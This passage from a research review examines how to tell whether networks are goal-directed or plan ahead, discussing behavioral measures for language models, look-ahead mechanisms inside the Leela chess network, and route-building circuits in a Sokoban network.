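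The calculation doesn't depend on how the mouse decides. A mouse that follows the single rule "turn toward the smell" gets the same score as one that imagines both routes and compares them. A thermostat would also get the top score for keeping a room near the set temperature, although it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

Real optimizers can get low scores. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal behavior in a small grid with a cliff along one edge, then made the task easier by enlarging the goal area. The score for the true goal fell although the behavior was still optimal, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. A system can also score low because it pursues a goal nobody thought to measure. At the other extreme, if the observer counts a system's own actions as its possible goal, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation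 gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence about the chosen variables, and warn that a low score does not rule out goal-directedness.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by observing behavior or by examining internal states. That seems too pessimistic about the score itself, since two observers who agree on the variables will get the same number. But they may well disagree about which variables to use, and they can't resolve that disagreement by calculating the score.

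For language models, the most useful measurement so far is probably the one by Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, because it tries to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability. Their formula is:

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it could take as many noisy measurements of each block as it wanted. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model estimated a height when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that accurately. If random towers averaged 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, and its actual towers averaged 16 cm, the model would score 0.5.

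Most of the eight models tested in early 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not eliminate the shortfall.

A fixed program that measures every block twenty times and stacks the two tallest could score 1 without considering any alternative plans. A learned optimizer could score badly because it was optimizing for something else, such as short answers. Everitt and colleagues assess only the goal stated in the prompt. This is a serious limitation because much of the worry about learned optimizers concerns unstated goals.

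Newer systems still fail in ways that are hard to classify. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to collect a set number of distinct valid items. The agents completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of the nine 100-item tasks in each condition. They may have lost track of their progress, which would be weak evidence about whether they plan.

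### Giving a network more time

A search can usually find better answers if it has time to examine more options, whereas a look-up table gives the same answer regardless of time. So an experimenter might give a network extra steps before it must act and see whether it does better, as researchers have done with the Sokoban network.

In Wang and colleagues' task with the 32 places, the network similarly had five steps to process the payoffs before its first move. It also output an estimate of the reward it would collect, and this estimate became more accurate over the five steps. The network was evidently doing some useful calculation before it moved.

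That calculation wasn't necessarily a search. Someone doing long division gets another correct digit with every step and never compares two candidate answers. Averaging more measurements of a block also gives a better estimate without any planning. Conversely, some searches don't benefit from extra time. A chess program that always looks exactly three moves ahead won't play better with an extra minute. Similarly, a network that searches within its normal number of steps may not have learned to use extra ones if it had none during training.

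### The look-up table and the reply from size

These tests, like any finite set of tests, cannot prove that a system searches, because a table could contain the right response to every one of them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that would seem intelligent throughout an hour-long conversation, although it only looked up each reply in an enormous list that its programmers had written in advance.

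But such a table can be far too big for a network to store. In Wang and colleagues' task with the 32 places, the payoffs can be arranged in about 1.4 billion ways, each arrangement has 32 possible starting places, and a complete answer consists of five choices between two moves, so a full table would take more than 200 billion bits. A recurrent network with 128 memory units, like theirs, has on the order of 100,000 weights, which can hold a few million bits. It can't have memorized the table, so it must have learned some regularity that lets it calculate the answers.

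This is a good argument against memorization, but it doesn't show that the calculation is a search. In the two-step task, for example, each trial can go eight ways (two actions, two rooms, reward or no reward), so there are 8<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, possible histories of 100 trials. No physical object could store a separate response to each, but the four rules of reward-as-cue give a response to all of them, and usually a good one.

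An observer might do better by choosing problems that seem to need optimization. For example, a network could be trained to read the coefficients of a polynomial and output the point between 0 and 1 where the polynomial is highest. Some polynomials are easy, while others are hard because they have several peaks of nearly equal height. The argument is that a network that has learned to optimize should do about as well on the hard polynomials as on the easy ones, while a network that relies on heuristics should do worse on the hard ones. If so, an observer could identify an optimizer by comparing its errors on the two groups, without looking inside the network.

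This test can misclassify networks in both directions. If all the polynomials are quadratics, a short formula gives the maximum. A downward-opening curve *ax*² + *bx* + *c* is highest at −*b*/2*a*, or at the nearer end of the interval if that point lies outside it. An upward-opening curve is highest at whichever end has the larger value. A network that had learned this formula would do equally well on every problem without searching. A network that tries ten evenly spaced points and keeps the best one is searching, but it will miss a narrow peak between two of them. Its errors would be larger on hard problems, and the test would wrongly classify it as a collection of heuristics. To avoid these mistakes, the hard problems must be hard for heuristics and easy for search, and choosing them requires already having a good idea of what both would look like in this network.

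The distribution of a network's errors doesn't always show whether the network searches. If a network picks the best of *n* candidates, its error should be distributed like the smallest of *n* random draws. Suppose the candidates' errors are independent and each exceeds *t* with probability *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>, the exponential distribution. The smallest error then exceeds *t* with probability *e*<sup>−*n*λ*t*</sup>, which is also exponential, so a more accurate network that doesn't search could have the same distribution of errors.

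A network's size can sometimes rule out a particular search, too. Suppose a program looks for the best whole number below *n*<sup>0.7</sup> by trying each in turn. For *n* = 2<sup>30</sup>, it has to try about two million numbers. A network with a million weights that doesn't reuse its layers can't hold that many copies of the same step, so it can't be running that program. It could still be running a search that tries fewer numbers.

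### What behavior can rule out

Behavior can rule out explanations that are specific enough to make predictions. Consistent switching after rewarded rare transitions counts against a chooser that simply repeats rewarded actions. This evidence needs careful analysis, however. Akam and colleagues found that in the simplified task a purely model-free chooser can seem to take transitions into account, because trials that begin with a strong preference for the correct action also tend to end in particular combinations of transition and reward. A statistical correction removed the effect. If choices also depend on rewards from several trials back, that rules out reward-as-cue as well. Good performance on far more new problems than a network could store rules out memorization.

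By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a system is not an agent with respect to an outcome if it keeps doing the same thing after its actions stop producing that outcome, despite having had every chance to notice. Behavior can directly show whether a system achieves a result reliably, at least under the conditions tested.

Behavior is much less useful for ruling out an optimizer in the 2019 sense. A network that does badly may be searching with a wrong model of the world, or for something the experimenter didn't measure, or only in situations the tests didn't include. Assuming that a system has goals and a model of the world doesn't remove the difficulty. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the agent has a world model and derive theoretical limits on how well its past behavior can predict what it will do in a new environment.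 Arghal and colleagues cite a more hopeful result, that an experimenter who can design the environments could in principle identify an agent's goal. This result assumes that the agent has a goal. It also requires the agent to pursue that goal optimally and generalize perfectly, which Arghal and colleagues consider unlikely for language models.

Researchers can rule out only the explanations that someone has thought of. They had been using the two-step task for four years when Akam and colleagues published the latent-state strategy, and a network can learn strategies that no one has described.

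## Look-ahead in a chess network

It is rarely possible to tell from behavior alone whether a network plans, so researchers have also looked inside networks, often ones that play games. Chess suits this work because people have long known how to write chess programs that search, so researchers have some idea of what to look for. Much of the research is on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine usually called Leela.

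Leela combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. The neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the policy network, the part that assigns probabilities to moves. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so each square has its own activations. A move's final score depends only on the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The network passes each position through its layers only once.

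The network plays well even without the search program. A slightly smaller version reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, which is below the best humans but far above most amateurs. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained another transformer of about equal strength on the evaluations of the conventional engine Stockfish. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that Ruoss's network was rated 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess but only 2299 in a tournament among engines. These ratings measure how well a network plays, not how it chooses its moves.

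### Signs of a future move

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the third move of a line is the first player's second turn. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should contain information about the rook move, and that information should affect its choice.

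They started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best continuation. They discarded any puzzle that a much smaller network could solve, since a simple heuristic might be enough to solve it. They also discarded puzzles that Leela got wrong, because nobody would know which line to look for inside the network, and puzzles in which the opponent's reply was hard to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

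For each puzzle, a program made a second board with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the winning move but barely affected the smaller network's output. The researchers patched activations from the changed board into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, which are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a move with probability *p*.

The changed square mattered most in the early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in the late layers. Both results follow from how the network takes in the board and scores moves. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move unexpectedly had a large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares on each board lowered the log odds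 by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

The researchers then looked at how information about the third move reaches the first. Squares exchange information through attention heads, and each of Leela's 360 heads has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that set how much information each square takes from each other square. Patching the head called L12H12 had a much larger average effect than patching any other. This head often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When the researchers set the weight connecting those two squares to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

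This result depends partly on the choice of puzzles. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, often because the first player has sacrificed a piece there. In the other 17% of the filtered puzzles, removing the single weight had less effect than removing the other 4,095. L12H12 may therefore be partly specialized for sacrifices.

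Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a type of piece moves: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads might help the network work out what the rook would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the relevant piece, but kept the connection to the square the piece came from. They used only puzzles that continue beyond the third move, so that there were further consequences to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

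Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the landing square of the third move, given the network's activations and the landing square of the first move. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a network with random weights, so most of the 92% came from what Leela had learned.

These experiments are good evidence that Leela uses information about a future move in difficult tactical positions. But each follows a single line of play, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several. In a 2024 post that shares the paper's title, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner strongly suspects that it sometimes does. Leela might instead examine one promising line and, if it turns out badly, fall back on a move that looks safe. Jenner also reports that the mechanisms seemed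 much rarer in random positions, and doubts that Leela has a general search procedure that someone could redirect to another goal. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective, and Jenner and colleagues did not look for one.

### Patterns that span several moves

A commenter on Jenner's post suggested that Leela might instead recognize patterns several moves long. In the puzzle with the knight, it could have learned that moving a knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is in the corner, another piece covers the king's escape square and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back and block the checkmate. It would also need information about h4, because the pattern fails if Black guards that square, so patching h4 would harm its choice of move, as it would in a network that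 looks ahead.

A network that looks ahead should generalize better than one that recognizes patterns. It could combine separate pieces of knowledge, such as how a rook gives checkmate and how a bishop blocks an attack, even if the combination never came up in training. A pattern recognizer would miss the block unless it had learned that exception. The commenter proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, while leaving one tactic out of the checkmate examples but keeping it in the move examples. If the network could follow its own moves to the end of a line and judge the final position, it should still predict checkmates that use that tactic.

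Jenner replied that memorized patterns and general algorithms lie on a continuum. A rule might apply only to a rook on h4, to any checkmate along the edge of the board, or to any attack that a bishop can block. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads seem to help look at future moves on many different boards. The commenter answered that no sharp boundary was necessary, because something that is clearly pattern recognition could still produce the published results.

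The commenter's argument works well against the probe and the patching of squares, but it is less convincing against the piece-movement heads. There the network seems to use general knowledge of how a piece moves to work out its moves from a square it has not yet reached, which is a large part of what a person does when looking ahead. The commenter accepted that Leela has general circuits of this kind and doubted only that it can chain them together in unfamiliar positions, which none of these experiments tested.

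Later in 2024 the commenter tried to test it with chess compositions, problems that people invent and usually make hard to guess. The commenter started with 193,704 problems from a German collection and removed those with unusual rules, faulty solutions or more than one winning move, which left 1,895. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them.

Leela solved the longer checkmates more often than the shorter ones. If it had found these moves by calculating to the end, the longer ones should have been harder, as they are for people. A player who has seen a forced checkmate is also practically certain of winning, but Leela's estimate of White's chance of winning averaged only about 40% for the problems it solved and 30% for those it missed, whatever the length of the checkmate. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to around zero even if Leela had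 chosen the winning move. The commenter concluded that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of the network's skill, but conceded that it might occasionally help.

Jenner thought that many of the compositions were too hard. Leela might pick the right first move because it looked natural, without detecting the checkmate, and its win estimate would then stay low. The paper's puzzles excluded positions where a much weaker network found the first move, so a correct answer was better evidence that Leela had detected the tactic. The commenter had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that it selected puzzles on which such networks do badly. The two sets of puzzles were chosen in opposite ways, and neither represents ordinary chess. Jenner agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength.

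Other results also suggest distinguishing puzzle-solving from playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4, a newer Leela network, only on puzzles, which seem to call for look-ahead. Its accuracy on a large set of puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 rating points.

Miłosz and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes with the length of a checkmate, and got the opposite result from the commenter. The two tests are not directly comparable, because Miłosz and colleagues used BT4 and puzzles from real games, and counted a puzzle as solved only if the network chose a winning move at every turn, whereas the commenter scored only the first move. Here "mate in 3" means that the winner needs three turns.

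| Length of checkmate | Whole line correct | Rough estimate for the first move alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Mate in 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| Mate in 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| Mate in 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| Mate in 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

The last column is an estimate that does not appear in the paper. After a correct first move in a mate in 4, the position is a mate in 3. If that position is about as hard as the other mates in 3, dividing 77.2% by 92.6% gives the accuracy on the first move. The assumption is crude, but the estimate suggests that accuracy fell partly because longer checkmates were harder for BT4, and not just because they gave it more chances to make a mistake.

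Even so, this is weak evidence for look-ahead. Long combinations come in far more varieties than short ones, so a pattern recognizer would have trained on fewer examples of each and should also do worse on them. The commenter pointed out a separate problem with their own result. People who compose short problems have few moves in which to surprise the solver, so they may put the surprise in the first move.

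### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the original experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth move changed Leela's choice noticeably in most types of puzzle. Patching that of the seventh had a small effect, and a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than one on a random network, so that move is probably close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

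Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In type 112, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In type 122, the second and third moves share a square, and in type 123 all three squares differ. Cruz found that L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth and seventh moves, mainly when the latest three moves follow the 112 pattern. The head seems to respond to this arrangement of squares wherever it occurs in a line. A single mechanism that works at several distances is harder to explain as a collection of memorized tactics, though Cruz says the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

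In type 112 puzzles, patching L12H12 lowered the log odds of the right move by 0.73, the largest effect of any head in the three-move puzzles. In types 122 and 123, no head stood out. A researcher who had patched heads only in those two types would have found little evidence of look-ahead and might have reported that Leela relies on heuristics. Leela may look ahead less in such positions, or it may spread the computation over so many heads that patching one at a time has little effect.

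Similarly, Cruz's probes could read the opponent's future moves from Leela's activations quite accurately, but patching the landing squares of those moves had no strong effect unless the player's own moves used the same squares. Jenner and colleagues had also been surprised that the second move, the opponent's reply, mattered so little, and suggested that it might be too obvious in their puzzles to make a difference.

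To find out whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz looked for positions in which it gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. Each move also had to lead to a predictable continuation and use different squares from the other. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions, and the groups Cruz analyzed contained 36 to 111 puzzles. Patching the landing square of the third move on one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other.

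This experiment is better evidence of look-ahead along several lines than anything in the original paper. It suggests that future moves on two lines affect Leela's choice, but it doesn't show that Leela compares the two lines before its final output. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one candidate automatically strengthens the others. Leela could still be searching without comparing lines, since a search program can also score its candidates separately and play the one with the highest score. It is still unknown whether Leela's score for a move depends on an evaluation of the position at the end of the line.

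In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied candidate moves in BT4. They approximated its layers with many simpler units, called features. Many of these respond to something recognizable, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. For a particular move, they switched off features one at a time, kept those that most affected the move's probability and connected them into a "pathway".

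The pathways for BT4's top two moves shared few features. On average, 7.05% of the features in either pathway appeared in both, and this overlap fell to 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move. Two random sets of features would share 0.17%. In positions with a strong preference, switching off a feature changed later features in the same pathway by an average of 67.1% and those in the other pathway by 1.8%.

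A search that examined candidate moves in parallel might produce this pattern, but so might a separate set of heuristics for each move. The network's design also makes separate pathways more likely, because it computes each move's score from that move's start and end squares. When the network's top two moves started from the same square, the overlap rose to 13.7%. Lin and colleagues did not test whether the pathways contain competing lines several moves long.

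BT4 seems unlikely to have run a strict search in one of their example positions. White can give checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Part of the network's computation was sound. When the researchers copied a feature for squares that the enemy rook defends onto h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%, as it should if the rook could recapture. But removing White's own pawn on g2, which is irrelevant to the checkmate, raised the probability to 91.7%. A program that tried each move and checked whether the game was over would have found the checkmate with or without that pawn.

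### Right answers that the network discards

Leela can also find the right move partway through the network and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised). To see what the network would play if it stopped early, they switched off every layer after a chosen point and sent the result to the usual output. These shortened networks played recognizable chess, and their tournament ratings rose from 351 with no layers to 1670 with all but the last. The full network was rated 2268.

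In some puzzles, an intermediate layer favored the right first move but the final output did not. In one, a rook sacrifice had a probability of 88% at an intermediate layer but 12% in the final output, behind two safer rook moves. Sandmann and colleagues used filters similar to those in the original study and found 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

The signs of look-ahead were still present in the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, removing the same weight in L12H12 again lowered the odds of the right move, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. The error seemed to arise later in the network. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favored moves that kept the player's king safe and reduced the opponent's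 threats. The right line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% of them Leela chose a quiet move instead.

To test whether this preference for safety was responsible, the researchers pushed the second-to-last layer's activations in a direction that gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This figure probably overstates how often Leela had found the right move in an earlier layer and then replaced it. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 more puzzles and fail 129 that it had solved before. Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change must have done more than recover answers that were already there. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, and a network that plays riskier moves will find more of them. Intermediate layers also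 tend to favor checks and captures, so some of them may have picked the right move without looking ahead.

An experiment by Sandmann and colleagues bears on this last possibility. They took the forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the right move was still ranked first just before the last layer. Removing the one weight in L12H12 dropped the move from first place in 29.9% of them. Look-ahead therefore seems to have supported many of the discarded answers, though the experiment doesn't show how many did not depend on it at all.

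An observer who saw only Leela's moves would count every forgotten puzzle as a failure, and might take the failures as evidence that the network doesn't look ahead. But someone who had found the look-ahead mechanism might expect Leela to play the move the mechanism supports, and would be wrong in thousands of puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues also used Leela's win estimate, but they measured it after a move, whereas the commenter had recorded it on the original board. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the estimate was higher after the right move than after the move Leela chose. This seems to contradict the commenter's result, but a high estimate on the original board would have required Leela to look ahead to the win. Sandmann and colleagues did the first step of looking ahead themselves by making each move before Leela evaluated the position.

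In two of their examples, Leela's estimate of the player's chance of winning rose from 4.5% to 97.9% after a rook sacrifice, and from 8.3% to 99.3% after a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate. The low estimates on the original boards agree with what the commenter found. Leela can recognize a winning position once it is on the board, as the high estimates show, but pattern recognition might be enough for that.

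The commenter's test comes closer to testing whether the network foresees the win, but a low win estimate doesn't settle that either. The network computes the win estimate and the choice of move in separate output stages on top of shared layers, so information about a future move could affect one without much affecting the other.

### Learning from a search program

Leela's training makes it harder to draw general conclusions from these results. An earlier Leela network, together with the search program, played games against itself. In each position the program explored many continuations and recorded how often it tried each legal move. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied was trained to predict those frequencies, so it had to reproduce the results of a look-ahead search in a single pass.

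The forgotten puzzles indicate how much information that target contains. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on them, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move and ranked that move first in 99.4% of the puzzles. These exact positions probably never came up in training, but in similar ones the network would have been trained on answers it could not easily have computed by itself.

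Training a network to predict the results of a search could encourage it to develop look-ahead, because an internal procedure that resembles the search would help it predict them. It could also make look-ahead less necessary, because a network with enough correct answers to copy can turn many of them into heuristics, much like the chess look-up table that a search program fills in. Nobody knows which effect is stronger. Either way, people wrote a search into the process that produced the training data, so look-ahead in a Leela network is weak evidence of how often it would appear without that search.

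Other chess networks only partly avoid the problem. Ruoss's network learned from Stockfish, which also searches. Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 further by having it play against itself without search, which raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to as much as 94.9%. But BT4 had first learned from search results, and in most of the puzzles it newly solved, it had already ranked the winning move second or third.

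Maia-3, a related transformer, learned to imitate human players instead. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) switched off attention heads one at a time and found that deeper layers matter more when the user sets Maia-3 to play at a higher level. The shift was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three, so it gives no sign that the deeper layers look further ahead. Litman did not test for look-ahead directly, and human moves would not be a clean test because people often calculate before they move.

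In a cleaner experiment, researchers would start a network like Leela's from random weights and train it only on the results of its own games, without a search program or a stronger player to copy. They could repeat this with several seeds and run the tests for the third move on each network. If the signs of look-ahead appeared, they could not have come from copying a search. However, such networks might play much worse than Leela. Jenner and colleagues' method needs thousands of hard puzzles that the network solves, so a weak network might look ahead but solve too few puzzles for the method to work.

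## A Sokoban network judged both ways

A small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is a better test than Leela of whether ordinary training produces look-ahead, because it learned from rewards alone and had no search to copy. One team has also analyzed the same trained network twice and reached different conclusions, because its methods and standards changed. In its 2024 paper, which supplied the definitions of plan and search used above, the team reported a plan inside the network but doubted that the network searched. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), earlier titled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then presented the network as a mesa-optimizer.

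### The game and the network

A Sokoban player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The training levels have four boxes and 8 × 8 usable squares.

The network is a DRC(3,3), short for Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It runs its three layers three times before every move, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid and updates them mainly from the numbers on that square and its immediate neighbors, using the same rule everywhere. The network has about 1.3 million weights, compared with Leela's 109 million.

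Its training was model-free, so the algorithm learned from rewards without simulating moves in advance. The network gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. After two billion steps of training, it solved 99.3% of new levels from the standard test set and 76.6% of a harder set.

### Time to think

Guez and colleagues suspected that DRC networks plan, partly because they play better with more time to compute. If researchers show the network the opening position ten times before its first move, its solve rate rises by 4.7%. The extra time often prevents a mistake that can't be undone. In one level from the 2024 paper, the network normally pushes a box to where it blocks another box's way to its target. With six extra steps of computation, it moves the boxes in a different order and solves the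 level.

The network also takes extra computing time even when researchers don't provide it. The agent, the character the network controls, sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its starting point without touching a box. This habit survives training even though each step lowers the score by 0.1 points. Most circles start within the first five steps of a level, before the agent has committed to a plan that could make the level unsolvable, and each step gives the network another run through its layers.

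The team tested this explanation in several ways. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and in these versions standing still replaced much of the circling. A few circles may be accidents, but most seem to be a way of getting more computation.

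The network might be doing useful computation without searching, though, by just filling in the missing parts of a single route. More time doesn't always help, either. The network solves one level with up to 16 extra steps but fails it with 32 or more.

### Drawing the plan on the board

To find out what the network was computing, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC(3,3) of their own for 250 million steps. They counted a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. (One of the five researchers, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, also belongs to the team that analyzed the other network.)

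The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, from which direction the agent will next step onto it and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it, if at all. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square, yet it predicted both far better than a similar probe given the raw board. Adding the numbers for the eight neighboring squares made little difference, so the network seems to store its plan for each square in that square's numbers. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

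The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several grew at once. In some levels the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues concluded that it was running something like a bidirectional search, which looks for a path from the start and the goal at the same time. But their evidence that the network evaluates plans came mostly from looking at such examples, and a process that corrects errors without comparing alternatives could also produce a route that changes over time.

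They had much stronger evidence that the plans affect behavior. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations to erase the short route and start the long one. When the routes were for the agent, editing the last layer made the network solve the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for edits of similar size in random directions. When the routes were for a box, the rates were 80.6% and 4.1%. Editing the first layer was less effective for boxes, with a rate of 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random edits. The random edits gave very uneven results, and the 200 levels of each kind were rotations and reflections of only 25 originals, but the difference in the last layer is too large for these problems to matter much.

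Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately the probes could read plans from a copy, the more additional levels that copy solved when it had five steps to think. This fits the idea that the network uses extra time to improve its plans. But both measures could also rise because the network was getting better at Sokoban overall, so the editing experiments are better evidence.

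### The first verdict

The team's 2024 paper had already reported many of the same findings about its own network, and nobody on the team doubted that the network had a plan. A probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The plans became longer and more accurate as the network had more time, and they improved faster while the agent was walking in circles than at comparable moments in other levels.

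To show that the network searched, the researchers needed evidence that it gave different plans different values and chose between them. During training the network had a second output, called the critic, which estimated the remaining reward. The researchers trained probes to predict the critic's output from the network's activations. Probes that could use the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation, depending on the layer. But every step costs 0.1 points, so a probe could do nearly as well by counting the squares the agent was going to step on, and the result didn't show that the network was evaluating plans. Probes limited to one square at a time explained only 41.0% to 79.2%, and the researchers found no sign in their output of separate values for separate plans.

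They also compared the network with A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of positions to explore and always expands the most promising one, based on the distance covered so far and an estimate of the distance left. If the network searched in a similar way, it should need more time on levels where A\* had to expand more positions, but the relationship was weak. The team concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly.

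### How the network builds a route

For the 2025 paper, the researchers stopped relying on probes and examined the network's parts directly. Each of the 32 numbers on a square belongs to a different channel, which is a grid with one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers.

They called 59 of these path channels. In a typical path channel, a strong activation on a square means that a box will later move down from that square. Other path channels do the same for the other three directions or for the agent, and some combine several directions. Most of the channels for a single direction cover roughly the next ten steps, while a few cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. With both ranges, the network can plan for one box to move right from a square soon and another to move down from it later.

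The network starts a route by computing short segments next to the boxes and targets directly from the picture of the board. Weights between neighboring squares then extend these segments. If a box is going to move right from one square, these weights also activate "right" on the next one, and a matching set extends segments backward from the target. The weights that let a route turn are weaker than the ones that continue it straight, so the network tends to turn only when the straight route stops. Walls and targets send negative signals that prevent a route from running through them.

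The same weights also remove routes that fail. In one test level, a route growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It went straight, turned later and ran into a wall. The wall produced a strong negative activation, which spread back along the route square by square, weakening it as far back as the junction. Turning at the junction then became the stronger option, and the new route met the one growing from the box.

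To check that the negative activation caused this, Taufeeque and colleagues made it positive. The network then kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a planned move had suddenly lost more than half its strength beside a square with a negative activation. Making the activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for the channels that hold distant moves and 48.9% for those that hold near-future moves. Negative activations have other functions in the near-future channels, which may explain the lower figure.

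When a box on a square could go in two directions, the near-future channels for those directions suppress each other. The stronger channel weakens the other, which then suppresses it less, until only one remains active. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. They built a level with two equally good routes for one box. Both routes were active at first, but within about two steps a slight difference between them grew until one disappeared. When the researchers deleted the weights behind this suppression, both routes stayed active.

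This part of the network developed early. If *s* is the average weight connecting a direction to itself and *c* is the average weight connecting it to other directions, the researchers' measure of winner-takes-all structure is

(*s* − *c*) / (|*s*| + |*c*|)

The measure equals 1 when each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others, as in the finished network, where *s* is about 0.5 and *c* is about −0.2. It was near −1 at the start of training and reached 1 after 19 million steps, less than 1% of the total. This was within the period when Bush and colleagues saw plans emerge in their network.

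### Testing the explanation

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing what they have stored should lower the solve rate more than erasing the contents of other channels. The researchers replaced a group's activations with the ones the network would have computed from the previous position with no memory of earlier ones. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To control for group size, the researchers repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

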